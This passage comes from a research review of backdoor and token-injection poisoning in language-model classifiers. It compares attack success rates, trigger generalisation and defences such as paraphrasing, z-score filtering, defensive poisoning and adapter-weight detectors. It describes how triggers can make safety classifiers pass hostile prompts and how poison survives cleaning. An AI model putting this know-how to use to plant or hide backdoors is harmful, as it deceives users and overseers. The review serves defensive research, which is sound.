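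The same model suggests why SSTI works well even though its labels are correct. At the start of fine-tuning, the classifier can't yet classify reviews, so p is about 0.5 for every example and a correct label raises w as much as a changed label does. If half of the dataset contains the token, the classifier can learn to use the token before the text. If only a few examples contain it, the classifier may learn to use the text first, and those examples then have little effect.

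In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) compared attacks that change the labels of poisoned examples with attacks that keep the labels correct, under the same conditions. The table shows attack success rates for BERT on film-review sentences with 1% of the training data poisoned, averaged over three runs.

| Type of trigger | Changed labels | Correct labels |
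|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 99.9% | 21.8% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.8% | 57.6% |
| Writing style | 60.9% | 38.4% |
| Sentence structure | 60.8% | 36.1% |

Accuracy on clean sentences was between 90% and 92% in every case, so a model like these would get about 10% of sentences wrong even without a backdoor, and some of those errors would count as successful attacks. With correct labels, the backdoor that used an inserted word, the closest match to SSTI, had an effect of perhaps 12 percentage points, which means the model had barely learned it.

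The effect of correct labels varied with the task. Attacks that inserted a word but left the labels correct succeeded 86.8% of the time when BERT sorted news stories by topic, but only 12.4% of the time when it detected toxic language. Dataset size may be part of the reason. The standard version of the news dataset has 120,000 training examples, so 1% is 1,200. A common version of the film-review dataset has 6,920, so 1% is about 69. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, comparing attacks at the same percentage can be misleading.

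The general pattern is consistent with other evidence. *HalluProbe* describes clean-label backdoors as usually weaker but harder to notice, and Liang and colleagues' clean-label attack on BERT-large had little effect. However, none of these comparisons used the Brown group's dates, models or injection levels. A direct test would inject the same tokens into the same number of examples, once with correct labels and once with changed ones, and measure the attack success rate for both.

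We also don't know whether the rule about counts holds when the labels are correct. In the simplified classifier, a review without the token never changes w directly, which would explain why extra clean data does so little against a label-changing backdoor. But extra clean data also improves the classifier's judgement of the text. When the labels are correct, this makes its errors on reviews with the token smaller, so the token should gain influence more slowly. More clean data might therefore offer some protection against token injection that it doesn't offer against other backdoors. Neither Souly and colleagues' experiments nor Lelle's test this, because their poisoned examples taught the model to give answers that would otherwise be wrong.

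Reviews that contain the token but have a different label should help more, because they lower w directly. Such reviews exist when, for example, the token is a date that occurs naturally in both classes. For a defender, the number of these counterexamples is probably more informative than the size of the dataset.

Token injection is also easier to find by counting tokens than a backdoor is, because it needs more examples. At the Brown group's lowest injection level on IMDB, the token's z-score is about 56, whereas a trigger in 25 examples would score only 5, close to the threshold for suspicion. But when an attack works with so few examples, as in Lelle's experiments, their labels are wrong, and someone who reads them can see that. Counting tokens and checking labels therefore detect different attacks, and a careful user needs to do both.

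### Triggers that turn out broader than intended

A model may learn a broader trigger than the one in its training data. Lelle's Qwen classifier came to react to a whole series of internet standards as the number of poisoned examples increased. With 20 examples, the original reference worked 53% of the time and other references to the series worked 26% of the time. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%. With 50, the other references worked 96% of the time, but similar references to other organisations' documents worked only 17% of the time.

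When Lelle used the same trigger on the small Llama model, the model responded to a different part of the phrase, an ordinary word at the beginning instead of the distinctive name of the series. Phrases that started with this word set off the backdoor 90% of the time on average, even when the rest was unrelated to the original, compared with 5% for other phrases. Nobody could have predicted this from the dataset alone, because the two models learned different triggers from the same poisoned examples.

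A second trigger, made of common words, gave a different result. After training on 25 poisoned examples, the Qwen classifier reacted to a combination of several words and still reacted after some substitutions, but it didn't react to any of the other kinds of phrase that Lelle tried. This backdoor was also less reliable, with an average success rate of 79%.

*ToxScreen* (2026) describes a backdoor that other members of the trigger's class could also set off, and the Brown group's dates fit this pattern. When an association is this broad, people who want to exploit it don't need the exact token, and defenders can find the association by testing any item of the right kind. But defenders don't know which kind to test, and Lelle's experiments suggest that the right kind can change with the base model.

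A broad reaction isn't proof of poisoning either. *ToxScreen* includes a safety classifier, built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose label changed with 97% of randomly chosen tokens. On a model like that, a suspected trigger that changes the label is weak evidence of poisoning. Testers should also try random tokens on the same inputs and check whether the suspected trigger changes the model's answers much more often.

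## Defences that screen or rewrite the dataset

Someone who downloads a dataset can try to clean it before training. They can reword every example, hoping to remove any injected token, or they can search for tokens suspiciously linked to one label and remove those tokens or the examples that contain them. The Brown group has tested only rewording on its own injections, although backdoor research suggests that searching would work better.

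### Paraphrasing by a language model

Paraphrasing is useful only if models can still learn the task from the reworded examples. Sekhsaria and colleagues tested this on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, with no injected tokens. They had language models reword the training reviews, fine-tuned three classifiers on them and tested the classifiers on the original test reviews. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT, scored 76.1%, against 79.7% after training on the original reviews. The larger Arctic model scored about 86% either way. DialoGPT, a model built for conversation, fell from 78.7% to 59.4%, but recovered when the test reviews were also paraphrased.

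Mateos Salles concludes that people can use paraphrasing "without worry of impacting model performance". The DialoGPT result gives some reason to worry, because a deployed model normally reads text that hasn't been paraphrased. A user who trains on paraphrases should therefore measure accuracy on original text.

To test paraphrasing as a defence, the group added one token to each affected review, so that the token always accompanied the same label. An 8-billion-parameter Llama or a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then paraphrased the reviews, and the group trained DistilBERT on the output. Between 3% and 21% of the tokens survived, depending on the paraphraser and the kind of token. The group then added tokens to clean test reviews and measured a "manipulation success rate" of 50.1% without paraphrasing and 18.8% with it.

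Sekhsaria and colleagues describe the fall from 50.1% to 18.8% as a 62% reduction that gives meaningful but incomplete protection. The protection was probably better than that. They define the rate as the share of test reviews on which the token moves the prediction away from the true label, but they may have counted every wrong answer on a review with a token. If so, the rate could not fall to zero, because DistilBERT gets about 20% of these reviews wrong anyway. It also could not rise much above 50%, because half of the test reviews are positive and half are negative, and a model that always gives the token's label is right half of the time. On this reading, the token had total control over the predictions before the defence and no detectable control after it.

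The other results fit this reading. The error rate stayed between 17.9% and 21.5% across all ten combinations of paraphraser and kind of token, although almost seven times as many tokens survived in some combinations as in others. With the Llama paraphraser, the error rate was highest for the kind of token that survived least often. If the surviving tokens were causing the errors, the error rate should have been higher where more of them survived.

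The definition could also mean that the group counted only predictions that the token turned from right to wrong. In that case, the full 18.8% would be real manipulation. The same model's error rate on the test reviews without tokens would show which reading is correct, but the group does not report it.

### When the tokens survive

Tokens that can be read as part of the sentence survive paraphrasing more often than markup or punctuation. A paraphraser is designed to preserve meaning, so it may treat a stray word as intentional. In one of the group's examples, the paraphraser turned an injected word into the title of the film. Paraphrasing can make an injection harder for a reader to notice, because the word no longer looks out of place.

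In tests limited to such tokens, three of the four paraphrasers the group compared most closely left between 47% and 67% of the tokens in place on average. The fourth, Google's Gemma, left only about 15%, but much of its output was fragments and stray instructions instead of reviews. A low survival rate is therefore poor evidence that the cleaning worked unless someone also reads a sample of the output.

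A larger paraphraser removed only slightly more of the tokens. The 70-billion-parameter Llama kept between 40% and 76% of them, compared with 52% to 79% for the 8-billion-parameter version. For several models in this test, the group appears to have used base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The earlier test used an instruction-tuned Llama, which may partly explain why fewer tokens survived there.

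The group then picked eight cases in which more than 75% of the tokens had survived. In each case, one token was used for positive reviews and another for negative ones. After training DistilBERT on the paraphrased data, the group added the opposite class's token to each clean test review. This changed between 62.4% and 85.2% of the predictions, and in most cases reduced accuracy to 3% or less. The model also became more confident when the token led it to a wrong answer.

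These rates are hard to compare with the 18.8% because the group changed the definition. In the eight cases, the manipulation success rate is the share of predictions that differ with and without the token. If the model already misclassifies a review, the token for the class opposite the true label matches the existing prediction and should not change it. A model fully controlled by the tokens therefore changes only the predictions it would otherwise get right, so the rate equals its ordinary accuracy.

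| | Ten combinations of paraphraser and token | Eight cases with high survival |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that survived | 3–21% | Over 75% |
| What the rate measures | Probably all wrong answers with the token present | Predictions that the token changes |
| Rate if the token has no control | About 20% | About 0% |
| Rate if the token has total control | About 50% | The model's ordinary accuracy |
| Rate after paraphrasing | 18–22% | 62–85% |

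By these standards, the token controlled the model almost completely in most of the eight cases, and paraphrasing had achieved very little. But the group chose these cases because the tokens had survived, so they show what happens when paraphrasing fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

Mateos Salles also cites the eight cases as evidence that the lower survival rates in the earlier test are enough to compromise a model, but survival was above 75% in all eight, so they do not show this. Nobody has published a test of manipulation at survival rates between 21% and 75%, and the averages for the three paraphrasers that worked properly fall within that range.

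Tokens that survive paraphrasing are also easy to detect by counting. The Rotten Tomatoes training set has about 4,265 reviews per class. If every review in one class contains the token and only 3% of the tokens survive, about 130 reviews still have it. If the token appears nowhere else, its z-score is about 11, more than twice the threshold of about 5 needed when searching a large vocabulary. Counting gives stronger evidence before paraphrasing, so a user who plans to do both should count first.

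### Grammar correction

Grammar correctors need less compute than a large paraphraser, and a stray word mid-sentence is often a grammatical error. The group tried a corrector in the style of GECToR, which marks individual words for small edits, and a version of Google's T5 trained to correct mistakes. It also ran several correction steps in sequence.

Between 70% and 95% of the tokens survived, and the combined pipeline removed only slightly more than either tool alone. Mateos Salles suggests that grammar correctors are designed to keep the writer's words, so they are unlikely to delete a word that is well formed on its own.

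These tests used only tokens that can be read as part of the sentence, not leftover markup, which an ordinary program can strip out without a language model. The group measured only whether tokens survived correction and did not train classifiers on the corrected text, but with so many tokens left, there is little reason to expect much protection.

### Filtering by z-score

He and colleagues designed their filter on the assumption that a trigger's link to its label is far stronger than any honest word's. The filter works in three steps:

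1. It calculates every word's z-score for every label.
2. It lists the words whose scores lie about 18 standard deviations or more from the average score.
3. It discards every training example that combines a listed word with the label in question.

The filter doesn't need a trained model or a sample of clean data. A second version scores pieces of grammatical structure instead of words, and a third filters by structure and then by words.

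The researchers tested the filters on four datasets, which contained film-review sentences, offensive posts, news stories and questions paired with passages. In each, they poisoned 20% of the training examples by adding a trigger and changing the label. The triggers were rare words, an inserted sentence or a particular sentence structure, known as a syntactic trigger.

They compared their filters with four older defences. Three of these examine the internal representations of a model that has already been trained on the poisoned data:

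- PCA finds the directions in which the representations vary most and flags the examples that lie furthest along them.
- Clustering sorts the representations into groups and discards the suspicious group.
- DAN measures how far each example's representation lies from those of known clean examples.

The fourth, ONION, uses a language model to find words that make a sentence less predictable and deletes them. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that each filter missed, as a range over the four datasets. It omits ONION, which edits examples instead of discarding them.

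| Filter | Inserted words | Inserted sentence | Syntactic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-scores of words | 0% | 0% | 0.5–26% |
| z-scores of structure, then words | 0% | 0% | 0.5–7% |
| DAN | 0–1% | 0–0.3% | 0.2–81% |
| Clustering | 0–100% | 2.5–100% | 0.7–99% |
| PCA | 51–69% | 65–77% | 56–81% |

The word filter caught every example with an inserted word or sentence, but in these tests it discarded between 0% and 25% of the clean examples. It discarded the most when a sentence was inserted in the film reviews, probably because that sentence contained ordinary words that also appear in clean reviews. The combined filter worked better against syntactic triggers but discarded up to 38% of the clean examples.

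PCA did no better than chance. On the film reviews with inserted words, it discarded 33.4% of the clean examples and 33.8% of the poisoned ones. Clustering worked on two of the datasets but missed nearly all the inserted words and sentences in the other two. DAN detected inserted text almost as well as the z-scores did, but it needs clean examples for comparison, which a user with only the downloaded dataset may not have.

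He and colleagues also trained BERT on the filtered data. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. With the combined filter, attacks that inserted words or sentences had success rates within 1.5 percentage points of those for a model trained without poisoned data. Filtering datasets that contained no poison reduced accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

ONION barely helped, even though it is designed to remove odd words. Attacks that used inserted words or sentences still had success rates of about 99% or more. ONION did better in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026), which used it on the text that a trained model receives. When the trigger was a rare word, ONION lowered the attack success rate in three of four tests, once from 84% to 29%, but the rate rose in the fourth. The difference may depend on when ONION runs. If it misses some triggers in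 the training data, those may be enough to teach the model the backdoor, whereas each trigger it removes from an input stops one attack.

Other results also suggest that a filter has to catch nearly every poisoned example. Clustering removed 97.5% of the film reviews poisoned with an inserted sentence, but about 340 remained and the attack still succeeded every time. On the news stories, the combined filter removed about 93% of the examples with a syntactic trigger, but the remaining 1,600 or so were enough for a 99.5% success rate. A filter can therefore remove most of the poisoned examples without making the resulting model any safer, as one would expect if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

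The methods differed more clearly at lower levels of poisoning. With 1% of the question dataset poisoned by a syntactic trigger, the word filter missed 0.4% of the poisoned examples and the attack success rate fell from 87% to 4%. DAN missed 72% and clustering missed 99%, and the attack worked about as well against either method as it did without a defence. On the film reviews at the same level, the word filter missed 17% and the success rate fell only by half, to 38%. A model trained on clean reviews gave the attacker's label to 17% of these rewritten sentences, so part of that 38% is ordinary error.

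### Can any existing tool sanitise a dataset?

Experiments by Sekhsaria and colleagues support the claim that paraphrasing and grammar correction do not reliably remove certain tokens, but not their broader conclusion that "none of the existing checkers and preprocessors can sanitize a dataset". Both methods change one example at a time without using its label, although the token is dangerous because of its link to the label. The researchers did not test any method that compares tokens with labels across the dataset.

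This omission is odd, because the group defines a spurious token by the uncertainty of its label. The group writes that this definition "implies a practical way for detecting spurious tokens" and refers the reader to a later section. But that section measures the entropy of a trained model's attention over a text, which is different from token-label entropy. The group calculated token-label entropy only for clean datasets.

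No published study appears to have run z-score filtering on SSTI data, but there are good reasons to expect it to work. The z-score depends on how often a token occurs with each label, whether or not the labels are correct. He and colleagues' filter should therefore treat an injected word in correctly labelled reviews just as it treated the inserted words in their tests. The injected tokens would also have high z-scores, even at the Brown group's lowest injection level.

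The cutoff of 18 standard deviations could still cause trouble. He and colleagues chose it after preliminary experiments on their own datasets. IMDB reviews are much longer than the sentences in their film-review dataset, so ordinary words appear in more of them and can have higher z-scores. For example, a word that occurs in 2,500 reviews, 90% of them negative, has a z-score of 40. A cutoff suited to short texts might flag many such words or miss the injected one. Checking for near-zero entropy as well would help, since the word in this example has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

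The filter's success also depends on what is counted. When He and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent words instead of single words, the filter failed completely against words inserted at random positions, presumably because the neighbouring word was different each time. Any single injected date may be rare, so a user can replace every date with the same placeholder before counting, and do the same for markup tags, numbers and place names.

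The filter's last step would also need to change from discarding flagged examples to deleting only the token. At the Brown group's highest injection level, every example of one class contains a token, so discarding flagged examples would delete the whole class. Token injection keeps the correct label, so removing the token leaves a good training example. The same method would fail against a backdoor with changed labels, because removing the trigger would leave the label wrong. Deleting a harmless word by mistake usually does little damage.

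An experimenter could settle the matter by running the Brown group's published software on IMDB at each injection level, applying the filter, and reporting how many injected tokens and legitimate words it flags. The counting takes seconds, and a model has to be trained only at the end, to check whether adding the token to clean test reviews still changes the predictions.

Even if the filter passed this test, it would be limited to classification, as Kim and Lee point out. It relies on correlation with a label, and a dataset of instructions and written answers has no fixed set of labels to count.

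### Why judging examples one by one fails

Injected tokens form a pattern only across the whole dataset, so a filter that scores each example separately is unlikely to find them. Recent studies of other kinds of poisoning have found the same weakness.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that the filters developers use to select good training text kept poisoned text about as often as its clean counterpart. For three published attacks, the difference was never more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the filters kept slightly more of the poisoned text. One of the attacks used a rare word as the trigger in film reviews or similar texts. Three complete pipelines removed no more of these poisoned texts than of the clean ones. A series of individual filters removed 3.4 percentage points more of the poisoned texts than of the clean ones, entirely because of a filter for unpredictable text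 that the published pipelines leave out.

Nobody designed these quality filters to find backdoors, but the results are still a reason not to assume that a dataset is safe because it has passed standard cleaning.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests filters that look for unusual or low-quality examples. The test data combined 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a dataset of mathematics problems. The filters included several anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means flagging every poisoned example and nothing else. Since the detectors flagged about 2% of the data, the best one caught roughly 40 of the 100. The poisoned examples were well written and on topic, and a film review with one extra word would mostly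 be so too.

*TraceGuard* (2026), which filters pairs of images and captions, takes the opposite approach and looks for patterns that examples share across the whole dataset. Poisoned examples should have something in common because they have to influence the model together. The filter adjusts how much it removes without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. It suppressed a range of attacks in tests of 19 configurations, but it can raise false alarms on clean datasets, and attackers who know about it may be able to adapt. A shared pattern may also be harmless, for the same reason that a harmless word may have a high z-score.

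Some poison may be impossible to filter out. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The paper reports that even someone who knows exactly how the poison was placed cannot filter it out. The attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text seems unrelated to the trait. Token injection is easier to filter out, because it depends on a visible item that a program can delete once someone has identified it. The paper recommends supplementing filters with audits after training and methods that inspect a model's internals.

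### Defences during training

Some defences leave the poisoned data in place and change how the model learns from it. Kim and Lee propose defensive poisoning, in which the defender plants their own backdoors and then removes them, hoping this will also remove the attacker's.

In the first stage, the defender adds four triggers to the training data. Each appears in 1% of the examples, paired with a string of random words as the response. The model learns these backdoors along with the attacker's. Kim and Lee found that the backdoors partly merged, so that the attacker's trigger sometimes produced one of the defender's responses and the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour. The two kinds of trigger also shifted the model's internal representations in partly overlapping directions, and the overlap was far greater than chance would explain.

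The second stage uses 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand. The defender makes a copy of each with a defensive trigger added, and trains the model to minimise

L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ(π(y|x_d) / π(y_d|x_d))

Here x is a clean instruction and y is its proper response. The first term, CE, is the usual training error on that pair. The instruction with a defensive trigger is x_d, and y_d is the random string the model learned to give in reply. The function π gives the probability the model assigns to a response, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the proper response despite the trigger and less likely to give the random string. The weight λ, set to 0.1, scales the second term.

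Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of a dataset of 52,000 instructions so that a trigger would make the model either rude or unwilling to answer. They tested both behaviours with four kinds of trigger on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, for a total of 16 tests. They used an OpenAI model to judge the fine-tuned models' responses to 218 new instructions.

| Defence | Attack success rate, range over 16 tests |
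|---|---|
| None | 36–96% |
| Further training on 128 clean examples | 1–95% |
| ONION, applied to inputs | 29–94% |
| Mixing in weights from a clean model | 0–83% |
| Defensive poisoning | 0–4% |

Defensive poisoning was the only method that worked in every test, but it made the models somewhat less useful. Qwen answered 90% of ordinary instructions properly after training on clean data, and between 77% and 89% after defensive poisoning. Llama answered 58% properly after training on clean data, and between 48% and 55% after defensive poisoning.

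The method is also sensitive to the number of defensive triggers. On a smaller Qwen model trained on data that would make it rude, four triggers kept the attack success rate below 1%, but with six the rate was between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to respond oddly to anything odd in the input. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure the attack success rate directly, so they might not notice that they had used too many. They could plant an extra backdoor that the second stage doesn't train against, and check whether it disappears.

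Nobody has tested defensive poisoning on token injection, and it may work poorly there. A model might well treat a rude answer and a random string alike, because both are abnormal whatever the question. But the label paired with an injected token is an ordinary answer, and was correct in every training example that contained the token. The association between token and label may therefore be too unlike the defender's backdoors to merge with them.

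Another approach is to train on only part of the data. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes a way to select a subset meant to represent the dataset without the poison. It was tested on two versions of a film-review dataset, with 5% of the examples poisoned by a rare word. The method largely removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell slightly on the version with five labels. SEEP, an earlier defence for text, had similar results. The attack changed the labels, so these tests don't show whether the method would also exclude correctly labelled examples with an injected token.

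*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey of work on images, recommends checking labels when the attacker has changed them, and inspecting representations or using robust training methods when the labels are correct. One robust method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, identifies the examples that a model learns unusually quickly and then trains the model to forget them. A model would probably learn an injected token quickly, so the method could also work on text, but it would also pick out clean reviews that are easy to classify.

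Sekhsaria and colleagues list several other defences, drawn from research on accidental shortcuts, but do not try them on injected tokens. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to do well on the group of examples where it currently does worst, though later work found that it can fail in very large models. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of a trained model, using a small, balanced dataset. For token injection, the token would have to appear equally often under every label in that dataset, which the user can arrange only after finding the token. By then, it is simpler to delete the token from the training data and train again.

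## Defences that inspect the trained model

People who download a trained adapter usually have no dataset to clean, and people who have cleaned a dataset can't be sure they removed every injected token. Both groups can examine the trained model by looking at its internal calculations or by giving it chosen text and recording how its predictions change. Most of these methods come from research on backdoors, and researchers have tested very few of them on injected tokens with correct labels.

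### Attention entropy

The models in the SSTI experiments process text with a mechanism called attention. To interpret one token, the model takes a weighted average of information from the tokens in the text, with weights that add up to 1. A model has many components, called heads, that each calculate a separate set of weights in parallel.

The entropy formula that measures uncertainty about a label can also measure how evenly a head spreads its attention:

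H = −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i. If four tokens get equal shares, the entropy is 2 bits. If one of them gets 70% and the others get 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits. For a text of n tokens, the maximum is log₂ n.

Sekhsaria and colleagues reasoned that a model that relies on an injected token should concentrate its attention on that token. They suggest investigating a dataset if the attention entropy for one class is consistently below 95% of the entropy for the other. In their main example, a positive review with 14 dates has an entropy of 6.895 bits and a negative review without dates has 7.595. The ratio is 91%, so the dataset would be suspicious.

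The group says the pattern held in every setting it examined, but it published only four comparisons. All four use the smallest Arctic model, one attention head and the same two IMDB reviews.

| LoRA rank | Dates in the positive review | Entropy, positive review (bits) | Entropy, negative review (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.627 | 7.584 | 87% |
| 1 | 14 | 6.895 | 7.595 | 91% |
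| 64 | 1 | 7.045 | 7.619 | 92% |
| 64 | 14 | 7.211 | 7.653 | 94% |

The group does not report the entropy for the positive review without its dates, or a false-alarm rate for models trained on clean data, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the dates.

Text length alone could explain much of the difference in entropy, because the negative review is longer. If each printed word, punctuation mark and date counts as one token, the positive review with one date has 193 tokens and the negative review has 314. Even attention would then give entropies of 7.59 and 8.29 bits, a ratio of 92%. This is already below the threshold and matches what the group found at rank 64 with one date.

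Dividing each entropy by its maximum corrects for length. With one date, the ratio becomes about 95% at rank 1 and 101% at rank 64, so this head shows no concentration on the date at the higher rank. (The calculation is less certain for 14 dates. If the model's software splits each date into five tokens, even attention would give a ratio of 97%, and the reported 91% and 94% would show some concentration.)

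The same problem would affect other datasets. If the texts in one class have 300 tokens and those in the other have 225, attention spread evenly over each text brings the ratio down to 95%. A better test would correct for length, use many texts and all the attention heads, and compare each text with a copy that lacks the suspected token.

The published ratios are also closer to the threshold with 14 dates than with one, perhaps because the model divides its attention among the dates. The heuristic may therefore be less sensitive to heavier injection. It also requires labelled text that contains the token, which usually means having the dataset, and counting tokens in the dataset is simpler.

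### Probing an adapter with candidate phrases

Lelle developed two detectors for people who have an adapter but not its training data, and tested them mainly on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen classifier that labels prompts as hostile or harmless.

With the first detector, the defender puts each phrase from a list of candidates in front of known hostile prompts and records the fraction that the classifier now labels harmless. The defender then calculates the average of these success rates and the gap between the highest rate and the average. A backdoor that reacts to only one phrase produces a large gap, while one that reacts to many phrases also raises the average.

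Lelle tested 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones with a list of 21 phrases, which included the trigger (a reference to an internet standard) and five similar references. Both statistics separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly, even after Lelle removed the trigger but kept the similar references. With all six removed, the gap detected 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the average detected 26, without false alarms. The adapters they missed were trained on only 15 to 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were unreliable.

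The lack of false alarms is weak evidence, because Lelle set the thresholds just high enough to avoid flagging the four clean adapters. A later experiment, with a longer list of phrases, included a clean adapter with a gap of 3.1 percentage points, which the original threshold of 2.5 points would have flagged. But on a larger Qwen model and a small Llama, that threshold flagged all nine poisoned adapters and neither of the two clean ones when the phrases resembled the trigger.

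The gap failed on Lelle's second trigger, a phrase made of common words. When the list contained nothing similar to this trigger, the clean adapter had a gap of 2.9 points and the three poisoned ones had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1. The average did slightly better: it flagged two of the three, and the third was on the threshold. The method therefore depends on guessing roughly what the trigger looks like.

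All of Lelle's poisoned examples had changed labels, so these results don't show how well the method works on token injection. It should work if the list contains the right kind of item, because an injected date can also change predictions on texts from other classes.

### Measuring the adapter's weights

Lelle's second detector examines the adapter's weights without running the model. The adapter changes 196 of the Qwen model's weight matrices. The detector measures the size of each change as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and then calculates the standard deviation of the 196 sizes. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the sizes varied more in poisoned adapters than in clean ones.

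Researchers often evaluate such a score by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 1 if every poisoned adapter scores higher than every clean one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

At 1.5 billion parameters, the score separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly (an AUC of 1), although the lowest poisoned score was only 1% above the highest clean one. At 7 billion, the AUC fell to 0.65. Lelle had four clean and 19 poisoned adapters of that size, and the poisoned adapter scored higher in about 49 of the 76 possible pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter. The random seed affected the score more than the poison did. The best of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried reached an AUC of only 0.70.

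On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the original statistic was almost useless, with an AUC of 0.56, but four others perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters highest by chance one time in 20, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from.

The threshold also depends on the LoRA rank. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. To set the threshold, a defender needs several clean adapters trained for the same task, with the same base model and rank.

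The statistic may respond to small changes in the training data, whether or not they create a backdoor. It was above the threshold for 1.5-billion-parameter adapters trained with only three or five poisoned examples, although their backdoors never worked. A harmless change might raise it too. The experiments can't rule this out because Lelle trained all the clean adapters on the same 546 examples.

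### Removing one word at a time

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, describe a method for someone who has the training data. They first train a temporary classifier on a balanced part of the suspect dataset. For each example in the class that they want to check, they remove one word at a time and measure

S(t) = f(x) − f(x without t)

Here f is the classifier's score for that class before it converts the scores into probabilities. If removing the word t lowers the score, S(t) is positive. For each word, the method averages S over all the examples in the class that contain it. It then flags the words with the highest averages and deletes the examples that contain them. The user trains the final model on the remaining data. The method increases training time by 19% to 32%.

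The method can find triggers that fit the subject matter because it doesn't look for words that seem out of place. The researchers created three attacks with such triggers. In the first, the name of a fictional social media platform made a classifier label people with a social media addiction as psychologically healthy. In the second, a common symptom pushed diagnoses towards high blood pressure. In the third, words about eyesight made medical chatbots recommend a particular clinic.

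The table shows the range of each attack's success rate across models. Besides the word filter ONION, it includes STRIP and MDP, which check how much a model's response changes when the input does, and BTU, which looks for unusual changes to the model's representations of individual tokens.

| Trigger | Models | No defence | ONION | STRIP | MDP | BTU | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform name | 3 | 95–100% | 67–76% | 86–93% | 22–46% | 65–73% | 25–44% |
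| Symptom | 3 | 69–96% | 51–73% | 27–77% | 44–65% | 25–42% | 25–31% |
| Words about eyesight | 7 | 31–100% | 0–86% | 24–89% | 11–83% | 20–89% | 0–52% |

SCOUT had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 10 of the 13 tests, but most of the attacks still worked at least a quarter of the time. The paper also doesn't explain why, on the symptom data, one classifier's accuracy on clean text rose from 79% without a defence to 94% with SCOUT. Removing training examples would not normally help so much.

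Afane and colleagues report no test with correct labels. The method could still work on token injection, since the temporary classifier would probably learn to rely on the token, and removing the token would then lower its score. But if a review contains 14 different dates, removing only one may hardly change the score. The user would need to remove all the dates together.

SCOUT also can't show whether a dataset is clean. It flags words above a chosen percentile, so a threshold at the 99th percentile would flag about 1% of the eligible words in any dataset. Many of them could be legitimate words such as "excellent".

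### Searching for an unknown trigger

Some methods try to recover a trigger without a list of candidates. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* introduced a scanner for language models whose weights are public. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data, including poisoned examples.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text and picks out notable fragments. It then scores each fragment for signs of a backdoor, including unusual patterns in the model's attention and output probabilities, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It requires no further training and no prior knowledge of the backdoor. AI News (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's weights and the software that splits text into tokens, so it can't scan a model available only through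 a company's online service. The scanner also doesn't repair models, so the user's main option after an alarm is to discard the model.

The scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models tested with backdoors that made them write insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant advance but warns that it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

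*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central premise on a backdoor triggered by a topic, in this case an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's own scoring method ranked this text second, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise. The text pointed to the right subject but would not have triggered the backdoor. The test covered only the sampling step, so it doesn't measure how well the complete scanner works.

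This scanner is poorly suited to detecting token injection. The Arctic classifiers in the SSTI experiments output only a label, so they can't reproduce their training text. Even with a model that generates text, there would be no single phrase to recover if the attacker injected thousands of different dates.

Lelle tried a simpler search that works on classifiers. It starts with 64 random phrases and changes one token at a time, keeping changes that push hostile prompts towards the harmless label. The search correctly separated all three poisoned adapters from the three clean ones, but the sample is very small.

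*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) studies small models that agree with a user's wrong answer when a certain phrase precedes the question. As the title indicates, the paper looks for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Because the attack trains the model to give wrong answers, it is closer to a backdoor with changed labels than to token injection.

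*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, these features distinguished prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers when they selected the features. They also found that a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the model's response, so disabling the feature may not disable the backdoor.

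### Filtering inputs during use

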